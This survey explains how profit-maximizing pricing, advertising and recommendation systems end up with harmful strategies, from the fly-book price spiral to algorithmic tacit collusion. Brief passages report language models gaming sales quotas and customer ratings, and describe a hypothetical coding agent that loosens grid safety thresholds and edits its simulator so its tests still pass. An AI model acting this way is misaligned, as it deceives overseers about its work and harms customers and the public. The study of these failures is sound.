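# Profit-Maximizing Objectives and Harmful Strategies in Pricing, Advertising and Recommendation Systems

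## Ordinary business goals and harmful strategies

Many companies let software decide what price to ask, whom to show an advertisement, and which post to put at the top of a feed. The software optimizes a number that usually measures something ordinary, such as profit, advertising revenue or the time people spend on a site. Some systems with ordinary goals have nonetheless kept prices high, skewed who sees a job advertisement, or spread divisive posts. The remedy depends on whether the engineers specified the goal badly or the software did what its owner wanted.

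An early case on Amazon's marketplace, which did almost no harm, arose from two simple pricing rules. In the spring of 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy a second copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies started at $35.54, and the two new ones started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page for days and explained the cause in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its only rival for a new copy. Some hours later, the rival, bordeebook, set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, an increase of nearly 27%.

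| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| One round later | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| Two rounds later | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57 for the more expensive copy, within two dollars of the last figure. Eight more rounds bring it to $23.7 million, its peak on 18 April. Starting from $134.97, bordeebook's price after the spiral ended, the same multipliers would take the price to that peak in about 51 rounds. If the climb began near that price, neither seller looked at the listing for about seven weeks.

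Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. Presumably profnath had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other. bordeebook probably had none and planned to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, so its price had to cover the purchase and leave a margin. Each rule makes sense against a rival who sets prices by hand, but together they made both copies unsellable and mainly hurt the sellers using them. In most of the better-known cases since then, the software's owner gains, while tenants, job seekers or the targets of a fraudulent advertisement are harmed.

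### From a business goal to a number

The fly-book sellers used fixed rules. Most commercial systems instead estimate how much each option would add to some quantity, called the system's *objective*, and pick the option with the highest estimate. A goal such as "more profit" usually can't serve as an objective until someone decides how to measure it, over what period, and per what unit.

In July 2018, Alibaba's engineers began letting a learning program set prices for thousands of products on Tmall, the company's retail site. They measured its success by revenue per unique visitor, or by profit per visitor where they knew the cost of the stock. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that total daily revenue varies so much with the number of visitors that it hides the effect of price. For everyday goods, revenue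 per visitor also showed no clear link to price (a correlation of 0.15, against −0.57 for luxuries), so the engineers rewarded the program for improving on an earlier period instead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), over two weeks of markdowns the program made a rescaled profit per visitor of 0.16 on 500 luxury products, compared with −0.04 on similar products that staff priced by hand. The objective counts shoppers only as people who buy or leave, and does not include what a higher price costs them.

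Advertising systems estimate the revenue from showing an advertisement once by multiplying the probability of a click by the advertiser's bid per click. Kocher and Arun (2026) describe this standard formula from their work at eBay in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*. A hypothetical 50-cent bid with a 4% chance of a click is worth two cents, so it beats a $2 bid with a 0.5% chance, which is worth one cent. Relevance to the shopper or the quality of the item counts separately only if engineers add a term for it or set an explicit limit.

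Feeds on social networks commonly rank posts by predicted *engagement*, which means measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. X, formerly Twitter, published its formula in 2023. For each post a model forecasts the probability of every kind of reaction, and the system adds the forecasts up with weights:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like. These weights give it a score of 0.33. A second post with chances of 0.2%, 3% and 20% scores about 0.16. In August 2026 X cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the other two weights held fixed, the scores become 0.16 and 0.14, so the first post's lead nearly disappears even though the chances of each reaction are the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which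 are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

An engagement score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and it may mislead. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that asked 715 X users about their values and then compared the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to get a boost into the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that anger them, and the formula counts those replies as interest.

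A firm can also move far from its original goal by replacing it with a series of proxies, each of which seems reasonable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project at a company that sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Managers wanted to keep the dealers as clients. This goal became sending them good leads, and then sending each dealer leads it would finance. Data on dealers' decisions was scarce, so the team settled on predicting whether a person's credit score exceeded 500. The company halted the project because the predictions were little better than chance. Had they been accurate, a program meant to keep dealers happy would have sorted borrowers by credit score. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely make such choices with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

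### Gaming the objective, and leaving people out of it

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One example is a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. Another is a robot arm that was meant to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's underside, and the program flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

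This definition rests on intention. Someone watching the block flip cannot tell that anything has gone wrong unless they know the designers wanted a stack. Intention is harder to identify in a business because several parties may each intend something different. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly and a model's "developers or users" did not intend it. Two of their eight tests resemble office work. In one, a language model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In the other, it must send customers a link for rating its service and can raise its average by not sending the link to angry customers. Every model they tested gamed most of the eight settings at least some of the time. The label "gaming" fits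 these tests easily, since a company gains nothing from a sale it will have to reverse, but it fits much less well when the owner is content with the result.

Owners can be content because many costs fall elsewhere. An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who makes the decision. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning sells more drinks, and the neighbours lose the sleep. A strategy is *antisocial* if it raises the objective by putting costs on people whose interests the objective leaves out. The software need not aim at those people. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase that stands in its path, because the vase counts for nothing and the detour costs time. (Formal models of optimization make the point precise.)

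One way to prevent such harm is a *constraint*, which forbids or limits some strategies no matter how much they would earn. For example, Alibaba's program could only set prices between a product's lowest and highest prices over a past period. A ceiling in either seller's rule would have kept both sellers' prices for the fly book from rising without limit.

*Reward shaping*, in the broad sense, means changing the rewards for different strategies without ruling any of them out. For example, a parent might pay a child to mow the lawn and deduct something for each flattened tulip. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer has to think of each penalty beforehand. A penalty for breaking a vase doesn't protect the other things in the room. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the term more narrowly means giving small extra rewards on the way to a distant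 goal. These can also backfire. Krakovna and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the program got points for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to circle through the same blocks over and over.

*Oversight* means people or independent checks that can monitor what a system does and change or stop it, as a health inspector can examine a restaurant's kitchen and close the restaurant. Good checks are often too expensive to run on every decision, so a system may act many times between checks.

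### Three diagnoses

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes two versions of a case in which Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, and political polarization rises. The software and the damage are the same in both. In the first version, Mark is dismayed, which Korinek and Balwit call a failure of direct alignment because the system does not serve its operator's wider goals. In the second, Mark learns of the polarization and "does not change course". They call this a failure of social alignment because the system serves its operator at the expense of everyone else.

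Social failures differ in what the operator knew, and splitting them on that point gives three possible diagnoses of a harmful result:

- The proxy missed what the firm wanted, so the firm has reason to regret the result as well.
- The firm got what it wanted and outsiders paid, perhaps without anyone at the firm noticing.
- Managers knew of the harm and accepted it.

Only a missed proxy is specification gaming in the strict sense. In the other two situations, the firm got the outcome it intended, and the problem is what it intended or was willing to overlook. The fly book is a missed proxy, since "just under the rival's price" stood in for "likely to sell", but it is a poor example of gaming. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an earlier collection of cases, reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks", and the book's prices came from two fixed multipliers, with no search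 for a loophole.

A company's diagnosis can change even if its software doesn't. If a harm surprises everybody in January, but managers learn of it from a report in February and leave the objective unchanged, it is an accepted harm by June.

What could help depends on why the firm's strategy is harmful. A firm whose system optimizes a poor proxy for its goal wants to fix the proxy and mainly needs better engineering, but a firm that profits from a strategy that harms others needs outside pressure to change, such as a law, a fine or the loss of customers. If managers already know about the harm, another internal study will probably change little.

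### Evidence that separates them

The effect on the owner's profit is the easiest evidence to interpret. If the harmful behaviour reduced profit, the system was probably optimizing a proxy that did not match the owner's goal. If it raised profit, a claim that the harm was accidental needs other evidence. The result can depend on the period measured, because a feed can hold people's attention this quarter and drive them away next year.

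A firm's response to a harm is better evidence of whether it intended that harm, particularly when the remedy costs it money. A company that gives up revenue to end a harm without pressure from a regulator acts as though it never intended the harm. Passi and Barocas add a sharper test for hiring software, where another target variable would sometimes serve the business at least as well and exclude fewer people from a disadvantaged group. If a firm knew of such an alternative and chose not to use it, the harm was not purely accidental.

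Showing that managers accepted a harm requires dated documents as evidence that they knew about it before making their decision. Such documents mostly become public through lawsuits and leaks. Accepted harms are therefore likely to be over-represented among the well-documented cases, and a lack of public documents is weak evidence of what anyone knew.

Code is limited evidence of how a recommendation system works and what its managers intended. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X has published, working backwards from the finished timeline. It found 13 points where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outside tests, such as those using dummy accounts, can show how a feed behaves but not why. Even complete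 code would show only what the company told the system to maximize, not what its managers hoped or feared would result.

Placing a case takes answers to five questions, which the fly book can illustrate:

1. What was the objective? Neither seller's rule had one in the full sense. Each held a fixed ratio to the other's price.
2. What strategy resulted, and did anyone design it? Prices rose by 27% a round. Each seller chose a multiplier, and nobody chose the spiral.
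3. Who paid? The sellers did, in lost chances of a sale. Buyers could still get a used copy for $35.54.
4. What did the company, a regulator or a court do about it? On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed.
5. What effect did anyone measure? Eisen saw bordeebook's price follow, to $134.97. That is 1.27059 times $106.23, so the spiral had ended while one of the two rules that produced it was still running.

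## What the theories predict

The fly-book sellers used fixed rules, but most commercial systems search many options for the one with the highest score. Theories from statistics, computer science and economics give reasons to expect that such a search will find harmful strategies more often than chance would. Their predictions can be tested against real cases.

### The unethical optimization principle

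In January 2018 a British newspaper reported that several car insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums to a fictitious Mohammed Smith than to a John Smith whose other details were identical. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) use this example in *An unethical optimization principle* to ask how often a program that searches for the most profitable pricing rule will choose a rule like that. Their principle is that the program is "disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy" unless its objective adequately accounts for the risk. "Unethical" here is an economic term for any strategy that customers, regulators or others might penalize, through fines, compensation or a boycott, if they found out about it. Penalties on Western banks for misconduct, for example, had reached about $276 billion.

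Each strategy has an apparent return A, which the program estimates, and an expected penalty C, which the program's estimate leaves out. The true return T to the owner is

T = A − C + Q

where Q covers every other error in the estimate. For an ethical strategy, C is zero. Suppose a pricing rule appears to earn £100 per customer and carries an expected penalty of £15. If the estimate is otherwise accurate, the rule really earns £85, but the program ranks it above an honest rule that earns £95.

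The program picks the strategy with the highest A, and rearranging the equation gives A = T − Q + C. If T − Q has the same distribution among ethical and unethical strategies, the average apparent return is higher among the unethical ones by exactly the average penalty. Their apparent returns will usually vary more too, because penalties vary in size. Beale and colleagues call the gap between the two averages Δ, and let the standard deviation among unethical strategies be 1 + γ times that among ethical ones.

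That "if" amounts to assuming that unethical strategies are just as profitable as ethical ones after penalties, and therefore more profitable before them. In a market where firms lose money by cheating customers even when nobody punishes them, Δ could be zero or negative, and the principle would give no reason to worry. Beale and colleagues suggest informally that profitable unethical strategies are common, because someone could presumably tweak almost any ethical strategy to make it slightly more profitable but unethical.

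Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical, and p the probability that the program picks one of them. The *unethical odds ratio*, written Υ (capital upsilon), compares the odds with and without the search:

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If Υ is 1, the program is as likely to pick a bad option as a random draw is. Suppose η is 0.05, meaning that one option in twenty is bad. The odds that a random draw picks a bad option are then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If Υ is 10, the program's odds are ten times higher, about 0.53, and its probability p of picking a bad option is 0.53/1.53, or nearly 0.35.

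### Thin tails and fat tails

A search for the best of many strategies discards all the ordinary ones, so the size of Υ depends on how many strategies of each kind have exceptionally high apparent returns (the tail of the distribution).

Take Gaussian returns first, which follow the familiar bell curve and have thin tails. Measure apparent returns in standard deviations above the ethical average, and let unethical strategies have the same spread but an average Δ higher. At a return of x, an unethical strategy is more likely than an ethical one by the factor

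exp(−(x − Δ)²/2) ÷ exp(−x²/2) = exp(Δx − Δ²/2)

which grows without limit as x rises. With Δ = 0.5, the factor is 2.4 at two standard deviations, 6.5 at four and about 18 at six. The best of ten thousand independent draws typically lies nearly four standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion lies about six above. Searching more strategies thus pushes Υ up, and nothing stops the rise. A wider spread (γ above zero) has the same effect even if the averages are equal.

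Fat-tailed returns behave differently. Here the chance that an ethical strategy's return exceeds x falls only as a power of x, as x^(−ν), and a smaller ν means a fatter tail. Unethical returns are stretched by 1 + γ, so one of them exceeds x whenever the unstretched return exceeds x/(1 + γ). The chance of that is (1 + γ)^ν × x^(−ν). Dividing by the chance for an ethical strategy leaves

Υ → (1 + γ)^ν

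The x cancels, so beyond some point a wider search no longer raises the ratio. The fixed bonus Δ also drops out because it is negligible beside a very large x. With ν = 7 and γ = 0.5, Υ is 1.5⁷, or about 17, so if 5% of strategies are unethical, the chance of picking one is 47%. With γ = 0.05, Υ is only 1.4. When tails are fat, a few strategies far outperform the rest mostly by luck, and a modest advantage seldom determines which ones.

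Beale and colleagues checked these results by simulating 10,000 searches for each setting. Each search covered 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. The fatter-tailed returns came from Student's t distributions, whose tails get fatter as the degrees of freedom fall. The table gives the probability that the best-looking strategy was unethical.

| Returns | No advantage | Higher average (Δ = 0.5) | Wider spread (γ = 0.2) | Both |
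|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10% | 41% | 54% | 87% |
| t, 12 degrees of freedom | 10% | 20% | 34% | 50% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 10% | 12% | 18% | 21% |

The 41% corresponds to an Υ of about 6.4, close to the factor of 6.5 at four standard deviations. Robert MacKay, who co-wrote the paper, told Axios in *Rooting out AI bias* (2020) that if a practice people would call unethical has an advantage, "it is quite likely the machine learning is going to find it".

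The same effect helps inspectors, who cannot examine 10,000 pricing rules by hand. In the Gaussian setting with both advantages, 39% of the 200 rules with the highest apparent returns were unethical. A compliance officer who starts with the highest apparent returns will find unethical strategies about four times as fast as one who samples at random. These are also the unethical strategies the program is most likely to use.

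If the designer can estimate the penalty and has the program maximize A − C, Υ falls to 1, because A − C equals T − Q by the first equation, and T − Q has the same distribution for ethical and unethical strategies. The program then picks an unethical strategy as often as a random draw would, which is 5% of the time if 5% of the options are unethical. To do better than that, the designer has to subtract more than the firm expects to pay, or forbid unethical strategies. Beale and colleagues favour adjusting the objective where someone can measure how ethical a strategy is, and otherwise suggest designing the search to reject unethical outcomes.

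Beale and colleagues describe their model as "deliberately oversimplified", and some of the simplifications matter for commercial systems. The derivation treats each strategy as an independent draw, but prices of $20.00 and $20.01 earn nearly the same. The result depends on the number of effectively independent options. In one test, they placed a random return at each whole number from 0 to 1,000 and joined the points with straight lines. The line contains infinitely many strategies, but the extremes were independent once they lay one or two units apart, so searching it amounts to searching roughly 500 to 1,000 options. Many real programs also don't sample the whole range. A program that makes small changes to last week's prices may never come near the extremes the theory describes.

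The definition of "unethical" is a more serious limit for the study of harm. If nobody will punish a strategy, C is zero and the strategy counts as ethical, even if it harms tenants or job seekers. Weakening a regulator would therefore reduce η without making anyone safer. The model also describes an owner who would regret the choice on learning its full cost, so it covers harms that arise because the objective omits a cost, but not harms that a firm profits from or knowingly accepts.

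### Objectives that leave something out

A second theory does not involve penalties. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who values several attributes of the world and a program whose objective includes only some of them. One of their examples is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes. Users' attention and screen space are finite, which the example represents by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100.

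Two attributes are enough to see what happens. Suppose the feed starts with high well-being and low revenue, and the program maximizes revenue alone.

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Optimization at first raises the total of revenue and well-being. At the start, one more unit of revenue lowers well-being by only 0.3 of a unit, but the loss grows to 1.3 by the time revenue reaches 8. The total peaks at about 14.1, when revenue and well-being are equal, and then falls below its starting value. Users are worse off from the first step, but even a company that could measure both attributes would see the total rise in a short trial and have no warning that it would later fall.

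Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the program can improve its score by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This alone is not necessarily a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

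Their main theorem gives two conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer put in the objective and whatever optimization method the program uses. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when each attribute adds less and less value, or becomes harder and harder to increase, as it grows. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A law could prevent the second condition from being met. If one kept well-being in the example from falling below 6, revenue would stop at 8 and the total would end at 14, higher than at the start.

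The theorem also assumes that the program runs its optimization to completion. A badly designed feed might be so far from optimal that revenue and well-being could improve together for years. And the model has a single person whose preferences cover everything. A company that never valued community well-being would see the last row of the table as a success, so the theorem applies to outsiders only if the total includes them.

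Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to let the program improve the measured attributes only in ways that leave all the others unchanged. Every gain in the score is then a real gain, but a program can hardly hold constant many attributes that nobody has specified. The second is to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the two-attribute feed, the designer would reward revenue until it matched well-being and then stop. This works if the program wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. A wasteful program could wreck well-being for a trivial gain in revenue before the next revision, so the only safe course would be to switch it off at once.

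In theory, combining the remedies leads to the best attainable state. At each revision, the designer rewards only the attribute most worth raising and the one least worth raising, and the program holds the rest fixed. In practice, somebody has to observe the omitted attributes to revise the objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call community well-being "extremely challenging to measure".

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to much more capable systems. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who foresaw either trick could rule it out,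 but nobody can list every such trick in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, though an agent with suitably limited capabilities can still do better than no agent. Their main result assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They relax this for groups of similar outcomes, but people who judge business practices can often generalize much further. Someone who objects to one misleading fee, for example, will object to most of them.

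### Paying for one task among several

Economists had studied this problem in human workers decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

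In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. Pay is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort, not on how the worker divides it. If α is positive, the worker therefore puts all their effort into the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. The homeowner therefore does best to offer no bonus for punctuality, despite wanting it and being able to write it into the contract. Home remodelling contracts rarely include such a clause. Commercial construction contracts often do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the work being more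 standardized, so that the buyer can specify and check its quality.

A flat wage works in the model because people are willing to do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Ranking software has no counterpart to this willingness, so if every post earns the same score, it has no basis for choosing among them. The nearest equivalent to a flat wage is to optimize less strongly, for example by stopping training early or keeping the program's behaviour close to an existing baseline. Marklund and colleagues discuss both methods and note that they also limit how much value the system can produce.

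The multitask model has other remedies that carry over more easily. An employer can separate the tasks, giving one worker the easily measured ones with strong incentives and another worker the rest at a steady wage. An employer can also restrict what workers do instead of paying them to do something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom call constraints "substitutes for performance incentives" and expect to find them where performance is hard to assess. An employer can safely give a salesperson on commission more freedom to run personal errands during working hours than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to work.

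### Goodhart's law

People often sum up these results with a maxim from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It restates an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 about monetary policy. The maxim covers several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four kinds.

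- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- *Causal*: acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching anyone.
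- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

If a measure differs from the goal only by simple regressional noise, picking higher scores still improves the goal, but by less than the scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, which is the gap between the measure and the goal. If the error has a fatter tail than the goal, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and pushing the measure further can make the goal worse. The paper suggests a rule of thumb for such cases. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top half may backfire, and safely picking the top 1% would require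 a correlation of 0.99995.

Fat tails limit the damage in Beale and colleagues' unethical optimization principle and increase it in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theory because the tails belong to different quantities. In the first, the apparent returns of all strategies, ethical and unethical, have fat tails, so luck outweighs the advantage of the unethical ones. In the second, the measurement error has the fat tail, so selecting for high scores selects for large errors.

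### Four predictions

The theories rest on different assumptions, but together they support four predictions about commercial systems.

1. Stronger search finds more harmful strategies. With the same objective and the same limits, a program that compares more options, or compares them better, should do more harm than the one it replaced. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) offers some recent support. On consulting tasks, teams of AI agents were more willing than single agents to put business goals ahead of ethics, although a team may differ from a single agent in more than the breadth of its search. Harm that stayed flat or fell as the optimizer improved would count against the prediction. So would a fixed rule that did as much damage as a learning program. This could well happen: Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign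 Goodhart's law*, describe a "benign" case in which the true goal keeps rising under ever stronger optimization, even as its correlation with the measure fades to nothing.

2. Harm falls on what the objective omits. This includes the owner's own interests, as when the fly-book rules left out the chance of a sale and the sellers lost it. Nearly every objective omits nearly everything, so the prediction is empty unless one says beforehand which omitted things compete with the measured one for money, attention or space. It fails if those things hold steady while the measured number climbs, or if the people whose interests the objective does count suffer just as much.

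3. Putting the cost of harm into the objective works better than asking for restraint. A request that leaves the scores alone also leaves the harmful strategy at the top of the ranking, whereas a penalty moves it down. The prediction would be wrong if a plain instruction or a voluntary policy reduced harm as much as a penalty of realistic size. The multitask model gives a reason for doubt where harm is hard to measure, because a penalty on a poor measure of harm is one more proxy, and a firm may do better with a constraint. A constraint is not a request, however: it removes the strategy from the search. Language models blur the line, since an instruction in plain words can itself change which strategy the model prefers.

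4. A remedy judged by a narrow measure moves the harm to what is not measured. If a company counts its success in complaints, or in the one statistic that a regulator checks, that number should improve more than the underlying problem does. Evidence against this would be a broader measure, which someone outside the responsible team had chosen before the change, improving about as much as the narrow one. Some displacement is compatible with a useful remedy, so the comparison has to cover total harm before and after.

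## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Two sellers of similar goods can each earn more today by undercutting the other, although both would earn more if neither did. Competition relies on that temptation. Rivals engage in *tacit collusion* when they keep prices high by reacting to one another, without an agreement. Economists think this is very hard for people to do in markets with more than a few sellers. Simulations since 2020 have found that simple learning programs, each pursuing only its own seller's profit, often settle on prices well above the competitive level. Economists disagree about whether the programs have learned to collude or have merely failed to find a more profitable strategy, and the answer affects which remedies could work.

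### Q-learning

Most of the simulations use *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error learning method from 1989. The program sorts its circumstances into a list of *states*, and in each state it chooses from a list of *actions*. For a pricing program, the state might be the prices that both sellers charged last round, and the action is its own price this round. The program keeps a table with one cell for every pairing of a state and an action. The number in a cell, called Q, estimates the total profit from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. Later profit counts for less, so with a discount factor δ of 0.95, a dollar next round is worth 95 cents now.

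After each round the program updates a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last round, and the program's estimate for cutting its price to 1.62 is 640. It tries the cut and earns 35.5, more than the 32.3 it would have earned by keeping its price at 1.78. But the rival tends to cut its own price in reply, so the highest estimate in the next state is only 600. With α at 0.15, the new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × (35.5 + 0.95 × 600), or about 635. The estimate fell slightly even though the cut raised profit in that round. In this way, a program can learn to avoid undercutting without a model of its rival, since the other seller's price is just part of the state.

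With some probability ε, the program *explores* by picking an action at random. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would learn little about the others. In most of the pricing simulations, ε shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market. Each program sells one product that costs 1 to make, and both set their prices simultaneously. They choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remember only the two prices from the last round, so each program has 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 cells. Customers buy one of the products or nothing. A lower price attracts more customers, but some still prefer the more expensive product. The programs start with no information about demand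 and cannot communicate, and each is rewarded only for its own profit.

In the main version, the probability of a random choice after t rounds, ε, is e^(−βt), where β is 0.000004. About 67% of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million. A session ends once neither program's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

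They compared the results with two benchmarks. At the *competitive benchmark price*, about 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its own price in a single round. At the monopoly price, about 1.93, the sellers' joint profit is as high as possible. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. The demand formula gives the following results per 100 customers:

| | Price | Buyers per seller | Profit per seller | Customers who buy nothing |
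|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.30 | 5.7 |
| Most common learned price | 1.78 | 41.4 | 32.30 | 17.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 | 27.0 |

The *profit-gain index*, written Δ, measures how much of the extra profit from full collusion the sellers capture. It is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at monopoly:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

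At a price of 1.78, Δ is (32.30 − 22.30) ÷ (33.75 − 22.30), or about 0.87. Δ averaged 0.85 across all sessions in the main version. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

Any price above the competitive benchmark is *supracompetitive*. At a price of 1.78, each seller earns 45% more than under competition. Customers who still buy pay 21% more, and three times as many buy nothing. This is hard to call specification gaming, because an owner who asked for more profit would have no complaint. It fits the diagnosis in which the firm gets what it wanted and outsiders are harmed.

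The result held under most changes to the market. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, whereas human subjects in early laboratory experiments almost never colluded in groups of four. Halving one seller's costs reduced the gain only to 76%. Random swings in demand reduced it to between 70% and 80%, depending on their size. A competitor that entered and left at random caused the largest disruption, pushing the gain below 60%.

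### A forced price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion in the economists' sense. Calvano and colleagues also require a *reward-and-punishment scheme*, in which sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate if they undercut them. They looked for such a scheme in two ways.

The first tests removed the conditions that such a scheme needs. Programs without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits did not sustain high prices either. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, and the coarse grid of prices alone could account for about 12%.

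Then they waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, and watched how both responded. In a pair that had settled on 1.78, the other program responded to the cut by lowering its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The program that had been forced to cut, now choosing its own price again, priced just above its rival. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The cut cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

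After a small forced price cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs dropped to about 1.55 in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is what punishment would look like, whereas a system merely drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away from it first.

### Would undercutting really fail?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, stopping the learning after two million rounds and testing the finished strategies. Its index uses prices instead of profits and averaged 0.67, which means prices went about two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level. Because profit barely changes near that level, this captures most of the extra profit, and the result is about the same as before. The forced price cut also had a similar effect. The program gained 3.5 per 100 customers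 in that round and lost 20.8 afterwards.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival dropped its price, typically to about 1.51, and the old prices soon returned. A seller defending a cartel has no obvious reason to cut its price when a rival raises its own. They concede that this is not decisive, because a rule against any departure from the usual price could cover increases too.

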